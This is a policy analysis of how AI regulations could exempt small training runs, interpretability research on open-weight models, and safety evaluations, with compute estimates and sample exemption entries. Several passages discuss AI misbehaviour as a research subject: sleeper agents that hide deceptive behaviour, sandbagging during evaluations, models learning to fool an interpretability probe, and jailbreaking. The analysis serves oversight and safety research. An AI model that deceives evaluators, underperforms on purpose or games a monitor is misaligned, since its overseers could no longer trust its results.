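Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it are that researchers may learn that the models just above it are safe, and that the rules start to burden organisations with few resources as computation gets cheaper. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and failures.

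A regulator who wants to keep exempt models at today's capability has to divide the limit by g every year, which soon makes it tiny. The table starts from a limit of 10^22 FLOP and shows how long a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, would take to reach the reduced limit at its full rated speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Limit after three years | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | Two weeks |
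| 10 | 10^19 FLOP | Nine hours |
| 60 | 5 × 10^16 FLOP | Two and a half minutes |

At g = 10, a student with one rented chip would need a licence for any run longer than a day, which no inspector could enforce. If small runs gain less from new methods, as Patel and Han's results suggest, the limit would not need to fall as far, but the regulator would have to know by how much.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly, so regulators who want to watch only the most advanced models would need to raise it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated by default as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models released by the end of 2028 will exceed this level and how many will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

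| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The April 2025 counts show where the trend started but are too early to test it. The forecast assumes that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. It also relies on a database that leaves out many lesser-known models, so the true numbers could be higher, especially near 10^22 FLOP, where the database likely misses a larger share.

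Raising the limit speeds up the drift in capability. If the limit grows by a factor h each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(K / C) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

If the limit rose fourfold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs, it would exempt more capable models sooner. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year (g = 3), training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would become exempt after 2.3 years, compared with 5.2 years under a fixed limit. At g = 10, it would take about a year and a half.

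The disagreement is about whether a model's danger depends on what it can do or on how it compares with the most advanced models. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be about as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026 unless defences had improved, which favours lowering the limit over time. But if the main worry is that new abilities will appear unexpectedly in the most advanced models, older capabilities matter less once people have tested them. Transformer would raise the threshold after each generation of models that turned out to be safe, but leaves open what to do when dangerous abilities later spread to smaller models.

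An exemption list has to deal with the later stage, when models can reproduce known capabilities with little compute, because those are the models it exempts. Growth at the frontier is therefore a poor reason to raise the compute limit, and evidence that the newly exempt models would be safe is a better one.

### Alternatives to a fixed limit

One option is to keep the limit fixed but apply it to effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. If a laboratory's methods were five times as efficient as those of 2026, a run of 2 × 10^21 FLOP would count as 10^22. This corrects directly for drift and is fair to laboratories that use older methods. But someone has to measure the efficiency of each laboratory's methods, and the result may depend on the size of the run used to measure it. A single official factor for everyone would be simpler, but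 after three years it would be 27 if regulators believed g was 3 and 216,000 if they believed it was 60. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure.

A limit could also be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would give a regulator a predictable workload. An exemption list could also use a relative limit, for example by exempting any run smaller than one ten-thousandth of the largest. But then one company's decision to train a bigger model would raise the limit for everyone else, whether or not the newly exempt models were safe.

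Capability tests are closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they come too late to decide whether a project may start. Heim and Koessler reject them as an initial filter for this reason and because of their cost, but recommend combining them with compute. An entry could exempt runs below 10^22 FLOP on condition that the laboratory stops and notifies the regulator if the model passes a specified test. Unexpectedly capable models would lose the exemption, and the starting rule would stay simple.

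A limit on pretraining loss would fall between a compute limit and a capability test. Pachocki proposes that leading developers agree on such limits and don't cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. More efficient pretraining would not make a loss limit out of date, because developers would reach the same loss with less compute. The limit would still drift as post-training improved, at roughly half the usual rate of progress if Ivanov's result holds more widely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares Anthropic's own loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but says it has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder and could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

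Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective or how it split text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal for a handful of leading companies, provided a reasonable third party oversees it. Auditing thousands of small projects this way would defeat the purpose of exempting them.

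Finally, a law could exempt organisations instead of models, as California partly does by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Such a rule avoids arguments about how to count FLOP and covers everything a large company does, including post-training and research on small models. It would also exempt most universities and startups. But it would exempt a small organisation however capable its models became, and the exemption would cover more capable models over time. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that AI chips become about 1.65 times as efficient each year. If chip prices stayed level and g was 3, the most capable model that an organisation could train on a constant budget would improve as if its compute had grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that this could let novices train dangerous models themselves, because they may be able to afford to do so soon after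 the leading models can help them make biological weapons.

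## Can experiments small enough to be exempt still advance frontier AI?

A small project can add to the danger from AI if the model it trains is dangerous, or if its researchers learn something that helps other people train a dangerous one. A limit on training compute addresses only the first risk.

Small experiments can advance frontier AI, as those behind the transformer did. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training all the models for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. That total is 0.4% of what a single run could use under a limit of 10^22 FLOP. The paper's translation models were harmless, but most language models since then have used the same design.

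A model's potential danger depends partly on how much computation its developers used. A finding's importance depends on how much computation is available to the people who use it, and they may have thousands of times more than the original developers. A laboratory also can't take back a method once it has been published, though it can keep a model's weights private.

### How much computation does a discovery take?

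Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and noted how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total computation of roughly 10^21 FLOP, the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

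Nine of the 36 needed almost no training. These are mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers don't have to train a model to find out whether the results are as good. Some still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on FLOP would not restrict this kind of work, but a limit on cluster size might.

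An exemption for runs below 10^21 FLOP would let through more than Barnett's figures suggest, because Barnett compares the cap with the total compute for each paper, while an exemption entry usually limits each run. But the papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later tests that showed an idea still worked in larger models. The catalogue also excludes post-training and whatever the closed companies have kept secret. Among innovations that needed significant training, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and far fewer innovations would fit under a fixed limit.

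### Do small discoveries work in large models?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

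But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and by extrapolation it reached a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. A second innovation, a corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, also depended on scale. The original rule, published in 2020, recommended too little data, partly because researchers had derived it from small models. The 2022 correction saved a factor of about 3.7 in compute at 2023 budgets. These two innovations account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The transformer figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

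Both papers can be right, because the transformer took little compute to discover, but most of the benefit went to developers with far more compute than its inventors used. Someone confined to exempt experiments could make a discovery like this without realising how important it was. They could also overrate an idea that did well in a small experiment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, for the view that many such ideas scale poorly. In either case, someone would have to run a larger test to find out, which would need a licence.

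The protection this gives depends on the rest of the law. If large companies can keep training bigger models under licence, they can pick out promising ideas from exempt research and try them. Under a ban like the one in the draft treaty, nobody could legally use those ideas at the frontier, so the ideas would mainly improve models below the limit, where gains have been much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues put those gains at less than 100-fold for 2012 to 2023, compared with a widely used estimate of 22,000-fold for large models.

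Some findings from small models do carry over to larger ones, and findings about optimisers seem to be among them. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam, a standard optimiser, had about the same advantage over an older one at every size they tried. Muon, a newer optimiser, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as fast as possible. The developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it.

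### Is research short of compute or of researchers?

AI agents can supply a lot of extra research labour but not extra chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other. They used yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies' compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

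Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee. Labour can make up for a shortage of compute when σ is above 1, but if σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu got both answers. A model that counts raw compute gave σ = 2.58. A second model counts the experiments near the frontier that a company can afford:

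E = x × (research compute / training compute of its leading models)

In this model, x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The model gave a σ indistinguishable from 0. The data aren't enough to show which model is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. An error in that ratio would cancel out only if it stayed constant over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

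If the first model is right, a laboratory with plenty of AI agents could make a lot of progress with exempt experiments by designing them better. If the second is right, its progress would soon stall, and the problem would get worse as frontier models grew. A run of 10^22 FLOP is one three-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3's but one ten-thousandth the size of a 10^26 FLOP run. So a fixed limit may drift in two directions at once, with exempt models becoming more capable and exempt experiments becoming less informative about the largest models.

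### What happens when agents run the experiments?

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy left one AI agent to experiment on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. The same changes sped up the training of a larger, though still fairly small, model by 11%. Karpathy expects the leading companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

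Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test, in which 18 AI models tried to improve the optimiser in the NanoGPT speedrun. The company ran 153 attempts, each on eight H200 chips, and scored them by how few training steps the small model needed to reach a target loss. The best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Fable 5, which had reached 3,010 after a day and kept improving for more than a week. At 10^15 FLOP a second for each chip, roughly the rate Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, Fable 5's attempt used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP. All the experiments in that attempt, including the failed ones, would together have fitted within the limit for one exempt run.

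Better-organised agents also seem to need fewer experiments, which fits Whitfill and Wu's first model, at least for small runs. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked in parallel on a small model's architecture, optimiser and training schedule. They needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. When both started from an already improved model, the teams found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100.

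Agents are less reliable on the wider work of a research company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that agents still struggle to identify changes that bring meaningful improvements. When experiments take little compute, agents can partly make up for poor judgement by running more of them.

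The number of exempt experiments could be very large. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes

6 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

Suppose a laboratory has 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. At 10^15 FLOP a second each, they provide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, enough for 420,000 of these runs. Each run would be far below a limit of 10^22 FLOP, but together they would use 50 times that limit, or about a sixth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The real number of runs would be lower because small runs tend to waste much of a chip's capacity. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* reports 45 hours on a newer chip, the B200, for a run of about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is a seventh of the speed assumed here. At that speed, the laboratory could still do 60,000 runs a year.

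If the law limited only the size of each run, a company with 10,000 chips could do about 30,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP a year. Together they would use as much computation as three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. This excludes the computation used to run the agents.

Companies would have good reason to use an exemption this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows that compute moves easily to unrestricted work. In August 2026 the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

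Automated research would be a bigger concern if it let AI progress keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

### Three entries, one project

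Suppose a university group compares a new optimiser with existing ones in 500 of the 100-million-parameter runs described above, using 6 × 10^20 FLOP in all. The table shows how three possible entries would treat this project and the automated programme of 420,000 runs. The yearly total comes from Barnett, who gives 10^21 FLOP a month as an example of a budget that resets.

| Exemption entry | University project | Automated programme |
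|---|---|---|
| Any training run up to 10^22 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same, unless the purpose is to improve the training of general-purpose models | Needs a licence | Needs a licence if it admits to that purpose |
| The same as the first, up to a total of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP a year for each organisation | Exempt if the rest of the university has left enough of the total | Exempt for about nine days |

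Exempting projects by size alone adds almost no work for academics, since a student can check a project with one multiplication. But size doesn't account for what the project might discover. An optimiser that halved the compute needed to train any model would equal nearly eight months of progress at the older estimate of threefold a year, and an exempt group could publish it without telling anyone in advance.

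Adding a purpose test would stop the project until the group had a licence, along with much of the work in university machine-learning departments, where optimisers, architectures and training data are ordinary thesis subjects. Most of the resulting ideas would be worth little, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, neither the student nor the official could reliably identify the important ones from small experiments. The test would also miss discoveries, like the transformer, made by people with another purpose. And a group could get around it by describing its optimiser work, perhaps truthfully, as a study of why training sometimes becomes unstable.

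Of the three, only a yearly total separates the university group from the automated programme. However, it does little to limit discoveries that need little compute. One month's allowance would have covered the published experiments behind about half of the innovations Barnett examined, and those for the transformer would have used 4% of it. Barnett also expects researchers short of compute to turn to methods that are more useful for models trained with little compute, which are the models an exemption covers.

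The yearly total would also be unfair to large universities. If 40 groups each ran a project like this one every month, they would use up the university's yearly allowance in two weeks, while a startup with five employees would have the same allowance. A company could set up subsidiaries to get more. Giving each research group its own allowance would help universities but make it even easier to get more by splitting up. Everyone would have to log every run, including failures, so exempt work would no longer be free of paperwork.

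A higher yearly total would remove much of the burden. At 10^23 FLOP a year, a university could run more than 160 of these projects, while the automated programme would still need a licence after about ten weeks. That makes a size limit with a yearly total the most workable of the three entries. The regulator would have to deal with important discoveries that took little compute later, when a developer applied for a licence to use them in a large training run.

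## Should interpretability research on open-weight models be exempt?

Most interpretability research could reasonably go on an exemption list. But an entry that just named "interpretability research on open-weight models" would cover stronger models every few months, and would include projects that change a model as well as those that study one.

One argument for an exemption is that anyone can already download the models, so requiring a licence would keep them only from researchers who obey the law. Another is that much of the research only observes what a model does internally, and regulators may come to depend on the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests of their outputs don't reveal. In 2024 researchers showed that they could detect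 this behaviour from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Barez and colleagues don't think interpretability methods can guarantee safety. Researchers often study a simplified copy of a model, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism in the copy doesn't prove that the original has none. But improving these methods probably requires access to weights.

### The entry grows with each release

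How quickly the entry expands depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which only their developers can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when each major open-weight release matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Several flagship releases since 2024 were between two and six months behind at launch, with no clear trend.

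The lag is longer for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for its successor, GLM-5.3.

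| Published | What the estimate measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photos (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General capability (Raschka) | 3 months |

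General indexes may overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. However, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

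Even if the lag stayed constant, the entry would cover increasingly capable models, because closed models keep improving. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2025, scored 146 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 on Epoch AI's index. If Kimi K3.1 Pro scores the same there, the top score among models covered by the entry rose by almost 20 points in eleven months. At Ivanov's average rate for open-weight models, it would have risen by about 12. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart.

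Some of the new abilities are dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

A cut-off date would stop this growth, but if a dangerous model came out after that date, criminals could use it immediately while safety researchers waited for a licence to examine it. A cut-off therefore makes more sense for research that could make a model more dangerous than for research that only studies its internals.

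### From reading a model to retraining it

Researchers often read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict something from them, such as whether a statement is true. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, which changes its behaviour but not its weights. In knowledge editing, they alter selected weights, for example to correct a fact.

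Researchers can also use what they read to guide training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a project that retrained a model to correct or retract its own false statements. The reward for each correction or retraction was a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The probe estimated whether the model had dealt with the error properly. Because the three scores are multiplied, a correction that scored well on the probe but was illegible or off-topic would get a low combined score. False statements fell more because corrections were added to the model's answers than because the model made fewer errors. The retrained model was safer in one respect and was also a better model.

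Understanding a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards. Barez and colleagues argue that this calls for care in publishing and using results but doesn't justify restricting the research, because openness lets others check findings and discover failures. That is a good argument against a ban, but a regulator could accept it and still attach conditions to an exemption.

Even projects that don't change the model may involve a lot of training. To trace how a model arrives at an answer, researchers often train a second network that represents the model's activations in a form people can interpret. Barez and colleagues report that one such tool can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Three thousand GPU-hours at 10^15 operations per second come to about 10^22 FLOP, the most the draft treaty would allow without approval. An exemption for "analysis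 but no training" would therefore exclude some of the field's main methods.

### Has interpretability made AI more capable?

There are only a few documented cases of interpretability research affecting AI capabilities. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that it historically had little effect on them, but lists some recent exceptions.

The clearest examples of interpretability research aiding AI development concern the design of models. In 2022 researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that detect when a sequence in the text is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. This work inspired the design of H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the transformer's standard way of relating words to each other. In a standard transformer, the computation for that step grows as n², where n is the length of the text. In H3 it grows roughly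 as n log n, so doubling a long text slightly more than doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it. Neither design displaced the transformer, though Barez and colleagues discuss Mamba, a later design from the same family as H3, among the alternatives to it.

Another finding led to a way to run models with less computation. A technique called the logit lens shows which word a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The prediction for easy words is often settled early, which inspired a method that lets the model skip the remaining layers.

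The review also includes the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data, but this is a doubtful example. The correction came from training many models of different sizes and comparing their losses, which doesn't require looking inside any of them. Without this example, the review has little evidence.

Interpretability research could have larger effects as it improves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) predicts that it will help with oversight, but also lead to more efficient designs and better training procedures. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is already working on training procedures. Its staff want to predict what a model would learn from each piece of training data and then change what it learns.

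In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI supports the research and thought it was not yet close to producing significant capability gains. But he expects researchers to come across serious capability gains before they understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety. He argues that they should then share their work only with people who have promised not to use it to build stronger models.

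One commenter replied that secrecy would do more harm than Soares assumed. Interpretability depends partly on software, which gets better when thousands of people use and fix it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then easily inspect their own models. Another argued that developers had so far improved models mainly by trial and error, and might turn to interpretability for ideas as experiments on large models became too expensive. Automated experiments on small models have since made some trial and error much cheaper, which weakens that prediction.

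Both sides were arguing about publication, and neither wanted to stop researchers from studying models. An exemption list can therefore exempt the study of a model while still applying the limits on training to any new model that results. The designers of H3 could have read about induction heads freely but would have needed a licence to train a large model with their design. As with other small experiments, the licence requirement would not stop the idea itself from spreading.

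### Does safety research need the newest models?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development worry that researchers confined to old or small models will produce findings that don't apply to the models that matter. They point out that before GPT-3 in 2020, people working on AI safety had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and they think the mostly theoretical work of that period achieved little.

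Suppose a finding has a one in four chance of failing with each new generation of models. The chance that it still holds after three generations is 0.75³, or about 42%. Researchers who could study only the oldest generation could not tell whether it still held.

People who favour a pause reply that a safety method has to work on models more capable than any that exist when researchers develop it, and that access to the newest model doesn't solve that problem. This is right, but it supports testing methods on several generations of models, not restricting researchers to one. An exemption that covered models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 would let a group develop a method on the oldest, predict how well it would work on the newer ones, and then check.

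Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier that a slow regulator could easily delay researchers more than the models' lag does. If open models trail by three to seven months and the regulator takes a year to admit each one to the exemption list, exempt research would be 15 to 19 months behind the frontier. If the regulator moved at the pace of Australia's 2019 revision, exempt research would be more than three years behind.

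Few laboratories can afford to use the most detailed methods on the largest models, regardless of what the law allows. Barez and colleagues consider some of these methods impractical for frontier models at present. Probes are much cheaper, so a strict cut-off would do the most damage to probing research, which changes models least.

### A sample entry

An entry based on these points might read as follows.

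1. A researcher may run any open-weight model published before 1 July 2026, record its activations and alter them while it runs.
2. A researcher may train separate tools to interpret the activations, using up to 10^22 FLOP per project.
3. A researcher may change the weights of a model version named in the annex, using up to 10^20 FLOP per project. This includes the computation for generating and scoring training text.
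4. Nobody may release an altered model or use it outside the research.
5. Work intended to weaken a model's safeguards needs a licence.

The date in the first condition admits GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 but excludes Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. A date is enough for research that does not change the weights. It would be too broad for retraining because it would admit every model released before July, including many that no official had examined, so the third condition names specific versions.

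The limit on tools prevents a company from training a powerful language model and calling it an interpretability tool to qualify for the exemption. An interpretability tool can itself be a language model. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a method called LatentQA, in which researchers fine-tune a language model to explain activations in words.

Take a university group that wants to know whether a model with 70 billion parameters internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and trains a probe on the activations. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the running takes

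2 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^7 = 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

and the probe adds almost nothing. The project is exempt if the model came out before July. The same study of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a licence, even though anyone can download that model and use it. This is the entry's least defensible result, and a good reason to move the date forward often.

The group then tries steering the model towards truthful answers. Steering changes no weights, so a limit on training compute would not restrict the experiment, and the first condition allows it. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can stop working without any sign of failure, so the group should test it on many kinds of text. It can also do this without a licence, but it could not put the steered model into a product. The entry would also let another group steer a model to write better code. That is acceptable while the gains are small, but if steering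 became a powerful way to improve models, the same condition would permit something much riskier.

Finally, the group retrains a model with a probe score as part of the reward, as in *Features as Rewards*. Each token takes about 10 FLOP per parameter: 6 for training, 2 for generating the text and 2 for another model to score it. For 500 million tokens, a 12-billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the project is exempt if the annex names that model. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the project would require a licence.

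Critics of this kind of training worry that a model will learn to fool the probe while continuing to misbehave. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire take this concern seriously and accept that developers probably shouldn't use these techniques on frontier models yet. A capped experiment on an older model is a comparatively safe way to find out how often models learn to fool the probe. But the cap only limits post-training compute, which doesn't measure how much the model improves. The regulator should therefore name a model version in the annex only if it would still be acceptable after becoming noticeably more capable.

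## Should evaluations of AI models be exempt?

Most evaluations are no more dangerous than giving a model an exam. Many involve no training, so a limit on training compute would not affect them. But some evaluators remove a model's safeguards, train it to be better at hacking, or ask people to attempt a risky task with its help. A list entry that exempted "evaluations" without qualification would exempt this riskier work too.

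### What evaluators do

The table draws on the methods named in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for developers of the most advanced models.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Asks questions with known answers and counts the correct ones | Little, unless the questions are themselves sensitive |
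| Task-based test | Gives the model a job, such as finding a flaw in a program | The model may produce something dangerous |
| Red-teaming | Tries to make the model break its own rules | Criminals may copy a published method |
| Elicitation | Uses better prompts, tools or further training to find the most a model can do | A more dangerous version of the model may now exist |
| Human uplift study | Compares people who have the model's help with people who don't | Participants may learn to do something dangerous |
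| Model organism | Gives a model a harmful trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | Someone may copy or misuse the model |

Elicitation matters because a low score can mislead. The evaluator may have written poor prompts, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The European code therefore calls for developers to match the effort of people trying to misuse the model, for example by fine-tuning it, so a thorough evaluator has to do much of what those people would do.

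This can take very little computation. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million more tokens takes

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

or about one 2,400th of a limit of 10^22. The figure is the same whether the tokens are solved algebra problems or working cyberattacks, so a compute limit can't separate harmless elicitation from the dangerous kind.

### The case for exempting evaluations

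A regulator that licenses large training runs needs to know what the resulting models can do, and shouldn't have to rely on developers to tell it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside evaluators are valuable partly because they can be free of commercial ties to the companies they assess. Requiring a licence for every outside test would delay evidence the regulator needs. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows for exempting safety evaluations.

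Outside researchers already have trouble getting access to AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 of credit to use its standard models, but reserves deeper access for a very small number of testing partners. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

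Legal risk is another deterrent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Many researchers preferred to test Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own computers without risking an account suspension. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others never started.

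### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

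The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, researchers would have to show that they had followed the rules. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers for access in advance, so that companies couldn't just favour researchers they like. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

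The European code goes further. Developers who sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, developers set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the promise doesn't protect researchers they turn down.

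In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations receive reports of security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party takes legal action. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also waives conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". It covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls.

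Companies still decide much of what counts as acceptable testing. OpenAI now accepts reports of safety problems that aren't security flaws, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that produce only rude language or easily found information. In one version of its policy on HackerOne's site, Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks but reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this kind of clause.

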